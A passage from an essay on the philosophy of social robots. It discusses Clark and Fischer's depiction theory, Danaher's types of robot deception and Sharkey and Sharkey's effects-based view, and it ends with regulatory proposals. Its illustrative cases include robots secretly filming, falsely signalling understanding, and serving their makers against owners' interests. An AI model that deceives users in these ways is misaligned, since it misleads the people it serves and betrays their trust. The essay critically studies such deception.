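Clark and Fischer reply that people also respond automatically to depictions. Viewers at a giant-screen film feel their stomachs rise when the camera passes over a mountain ridge, and Clark himself sometimes yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. This is true, but if the theory fits both deliberate pretence and involuntary lapses, it becomes harder to say what would count against it. Christoph Bartneck similarly objects, in a commentary published with Clark and Fischer's article, that the theory has many concepts and only vague relations between them. Researchers could test the theory by showing two groups the same robot and telling them different things about what its makers intended. If people construe the robot as a depiction, the two groups should interpret it differently.

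Some people may not be pretending. They might see robots as social agents with more limited capacities and moral rights than humans, as Friedman and Tasimi (2023) suggest in *The second-order problem of other minds*. Clark and Fischer answer similar objections by saying that if people see a robot "as" a real agent, it can't be one. This reply misses the point, because their theory is about how people construe robots, and people can be mistaken. A child who mistakenly thinks a puppet is alive isn't pretending.

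The Swedish pilot survey by Thellman and colleagues gives the depiction theory some support, since hardly any respondents believed that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. But some didn't know, and people who are unsure whether a robot has a mind aren't simply pretending that it has one.

### Pity for a toy dinosaur

People can have strong feelings about robots. In a study that Clark and Fischer cite, adults watched a video of a man either stroking Pleo, a small dinosaur robot, or choking it and banging its head on a table. Those who saw the violent version were more physiologically aroused and reported more pity for Pleo. In an online forum, owners of the robot dog Aibo described it as a pal or a member of the family, although 75% of their postings also contained words such as "battery", "toy" or "computer".

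Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar object that emotions about fiction do not usually motivate people the way other emotions do, but that some people's emotions about robots do. Clark and Fischer reply that an emotion is real whatever its source. About a fifth of 150 students cried at a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, and their sadness about a fictional mother was real.

The students could not help the mother in the film, whereas the owner of a whimpering robot dog can pick it up. Pity for a fictional character can therefore lead to action when the character is in the same room, which makes the depiction theory more plausible than the comparison with films suggests. But if the owner gave up a holiday because she thought the dog would suffer alone, it would be hard to believe that she was only playing along.

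### Whose nod is it?

Clark and Fischer hold that a complete depiction of a social agent has to include its acts of communication, such as nods. When the household robot nods, a motor lowers its head, and the owner imagines a character agreeing with her. The character is fictional, so it can't give the nod its meaning. On this theory, the meaning comes largely from the robot's makers, who intend others to recognise the movement as a nod. The nod then has derived intentionality, like the lines a playwright gives to Hamlet.

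A puppeteer decides when a puppet nods, but nobody at the company that built the robot decided that it should nod when its owner complained about the rain this morning. If a language model selected the nod, the engineers might not be able to explain why. They are more like a director who asks actors to improvise and is responsible for the performance without having meant each line.

Clark and Fischer compare robots to employees. If Susan, who works in a bakery, insults a customer, the customer will blame her but hold the bakery legally responsible. If Asimo accidentally dented Ben's car, Ben would seek damages from the people responsible for the robot, not from the character Asimo. But Susan means what she says, and her words do not get their meaning from the bakery's liability. So a company can be responsible for its robot's nod whether or not the robot has states with meaning of their own.

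A robot can also depict a state that it is really in, just as an actor who plays an exhausted man may be exhausted himself. The robot's designers may have chosen a head tilt because it looks puzzled, and made it occur only when the program can't choose between two interpretations of a request. Unlike the actor's audience, the robot's owner needs to know whether the depicted state is real, so that she can tell whether the robot has worked out what she wants.

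Clark and Fischer insist that however humanlike robots become, they will always be artefacts that depict social agents. This follows partly from their definition of a genuine social agent as a living being. They say that presenting robots as anything other than depictions "would be to engage in deception". They also warn against predicting that robots will one day really do what they now only depict. They cite Herbert Simon's suggestion in about 1970 that people would be able to talk with computers within ten to twenty years, and remark that fifty years later there was still no such computer. Language models now hold such conversations, so the example no longer supports their caution.

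### False signals and hidden cameras

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a robot's signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations that people normally have of such a signal and serves some ulterior purpose, which may be the robot's or somebody else's. He distinguishes three forms of deception by what the signal misleads people about:

- In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world, as when a medical robot gives a false impression of someone's health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
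- In superficial state deception, it signals a capacity or internal state that it lacks.
- In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. For example, a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

If the household robot tilts its head after every question, most people would say it is signalling an uncertainty it doesn't have. Danaher argues that such cases are usually not deception. He thinks people should judge robots the way his partner has to judge his love for her, which she can't feel, by what he does. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to believe it does, and should respond accordingly. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism, and says it is about what evidence we should use, not about what minds are.

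He accepts that a single cue can mislead. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, so an observer should check whether it can describe what somebody is wearing, or whether its gaze follows that person around the room. By this standard, the robot's owner could discover that its head tilt was not a sign of puzzlement by noticing that it also responded this way to simple greetings or a squeaking door.

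But an engineer can also read a robot's code, so behaviour isn't the only evidence. Danaher argues that what is inside something shouldn't override consistent behaviour, and mentions people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like anyone else. These people show only that unusual insides sometimes don't matter. Behaviour is also weaker evidence when a company has designed it to give a certain impression, since the robot might behave that way whether or not it had the state its behaviour suggests.

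Danaher also argues that it is better to give moral consideration to too many beings than too few. This may be a good reason to treat a robot gently in case it has feelings, but it isn't evidence that the robot has them, and it would not excuse a company for telling customers that the robot does.

### Whose purposes does the nod serve?

Danaher regards hidden state deception as much more serious. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a contract between buyer and seller, and thick relations, such as friendship and family ties, which carry duties of loyalty. A robot barista may have only a thin relation with its customers, but companies sell some robots as companions, and their owners come to share a history with them. Danaher calls it betrayal when a companion robot secretly works against its owner's interests.

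Many people seem to agree that concealment is worse. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, nearly 500 people judged stories about robots in medical, cleaning and retail settings. They disapproved most of hidden deception, such as a cleaning robot secretly filming, and were more favourable to a robot lying about the world to spare a patient emotional pain.

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play writes the love letters another man uses to win Roxane. Suppose a household robot nods sympathetically whenever its owner talks about her health, and its maker sells what she says to advertisers. Even if she is right that the robot nods because it has processed her words, she would be wrong about why it encourages her to keep talking.

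### Deception without a liar

Some philosophers say that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper apply this to Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. They see no deception, because Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that people can be deceived even if nobody meant to deceive them. Birds avoid eating the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the monarch, which they recognise as inedible, but the viceroy does not intend to deceive them. Similarly, some people with dementia come to believe that a baby doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed for it, though the toymakers did not intend this.

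The viceroy butterfly is a better example of deception than the doll that people with dementia mistake for a baby. Deception requires more than a false belief, since a coat on a hook doesn't deceive someone who mistakes it for a burglar. The viceroy's markings have spread because they mislead birds. The doll looks like a baby for other reasons, so the belief that it is one is closer to an ordinary mistake.

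A robot's gestures can resemble the butterfly's markings. Suppose a company tries out ten head movements and keeps the one that makes customers most confident that the robot has understood them. If the robot makes this movement whether or not it has understood, the movement has survived because it produces a belief that is often false. It would be reasonable to call this deception even if nobody at the company wanted customers to believe anything false.

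Sharkey and Sharkey don't think all deception by robots is wrong. They judge it by its effects, and cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve vulnerable people's well-being. They worry that people who believe a robot cares about them may confide in it or neglect human friends, and that relatives may visit an older person less because she seems to have company. They also worry that people who overestimate what a robot understands may give it work it can't do. A robot minding children, for example, would need to distinguish a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who pokes them into a toaster.

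They admit that some of these dangers are speculative, partly because it would be unethical to leave children with only robots for company to measure the effects. The danger of overestimation is easier to test and more relevant to nods. A carer who has seen a robot nod at an instruction may leave the room without checking that the robot has understood. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that the long-term consequences of robot deception deserve more attention. One possible consequence is that people who have met many robots that nod at everything will stop relying on nods, even from robots that nod only when they have processed a request.

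### Knowing that it is a performance

A defender of such robots can reply that people know they are watching a performance. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates to stage magic. As Sharkey and Sharkey describe his account, designers and users create the performance together, and the users may know that it is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for an audience that understands robots reasonably well, but think it is less likely to be true of young children or older people with cognitive difficulties.

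Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, compares the robot Smooth with Chatty Cathy, a talking doll that says "I love you" when someone pulls a ring in its back. The ring makes it fairly obvious where the doll's words come from. Smooth has no such ring. It approaches people and says "I wonder if you would like something to drink". Carroll thinks that anyone who concludes from this that Smooth can wonder about things has been deceived.

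Even a well-informed adult needs to know which parts of a performance are pretence. The owner of the household robot may be certain that it never feels puzzled, and still take its head tilt as a sign that it hasn't heard her. Her belief is about the machine itself, not a character it plays, and it will often be false if the robot tilts its head after every question. Telling her that the robot is only a machine would not correct this belief.

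Some proposed rules have the same problem. Under the fourth principle of robotics published by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, robots should not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and their "machine nature" should be transparent. A robot could comply by being obviously a machine and still nod at instructions it had failed to process. Matthias Scheutz has proposed a law requiring a robot to keep reminding people that it is a machine without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would stop people becoming attached to the robot, and the reminders might spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet.

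They would rather put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as regulators do with medicines. Robots for sensitive uses, such as caring for young children, would be prohibited until their makers produced convincing evidence of benefit. They also suggest limits on advertising that exaggerates what robots can do, such as descriptions of a robot called Cozmo as having "real emotions". An honest description of a head tilt could be a short sentence in the manual saying that the robot tilts its head when its speech recognition fails, or that it does so after every question because customers like it.
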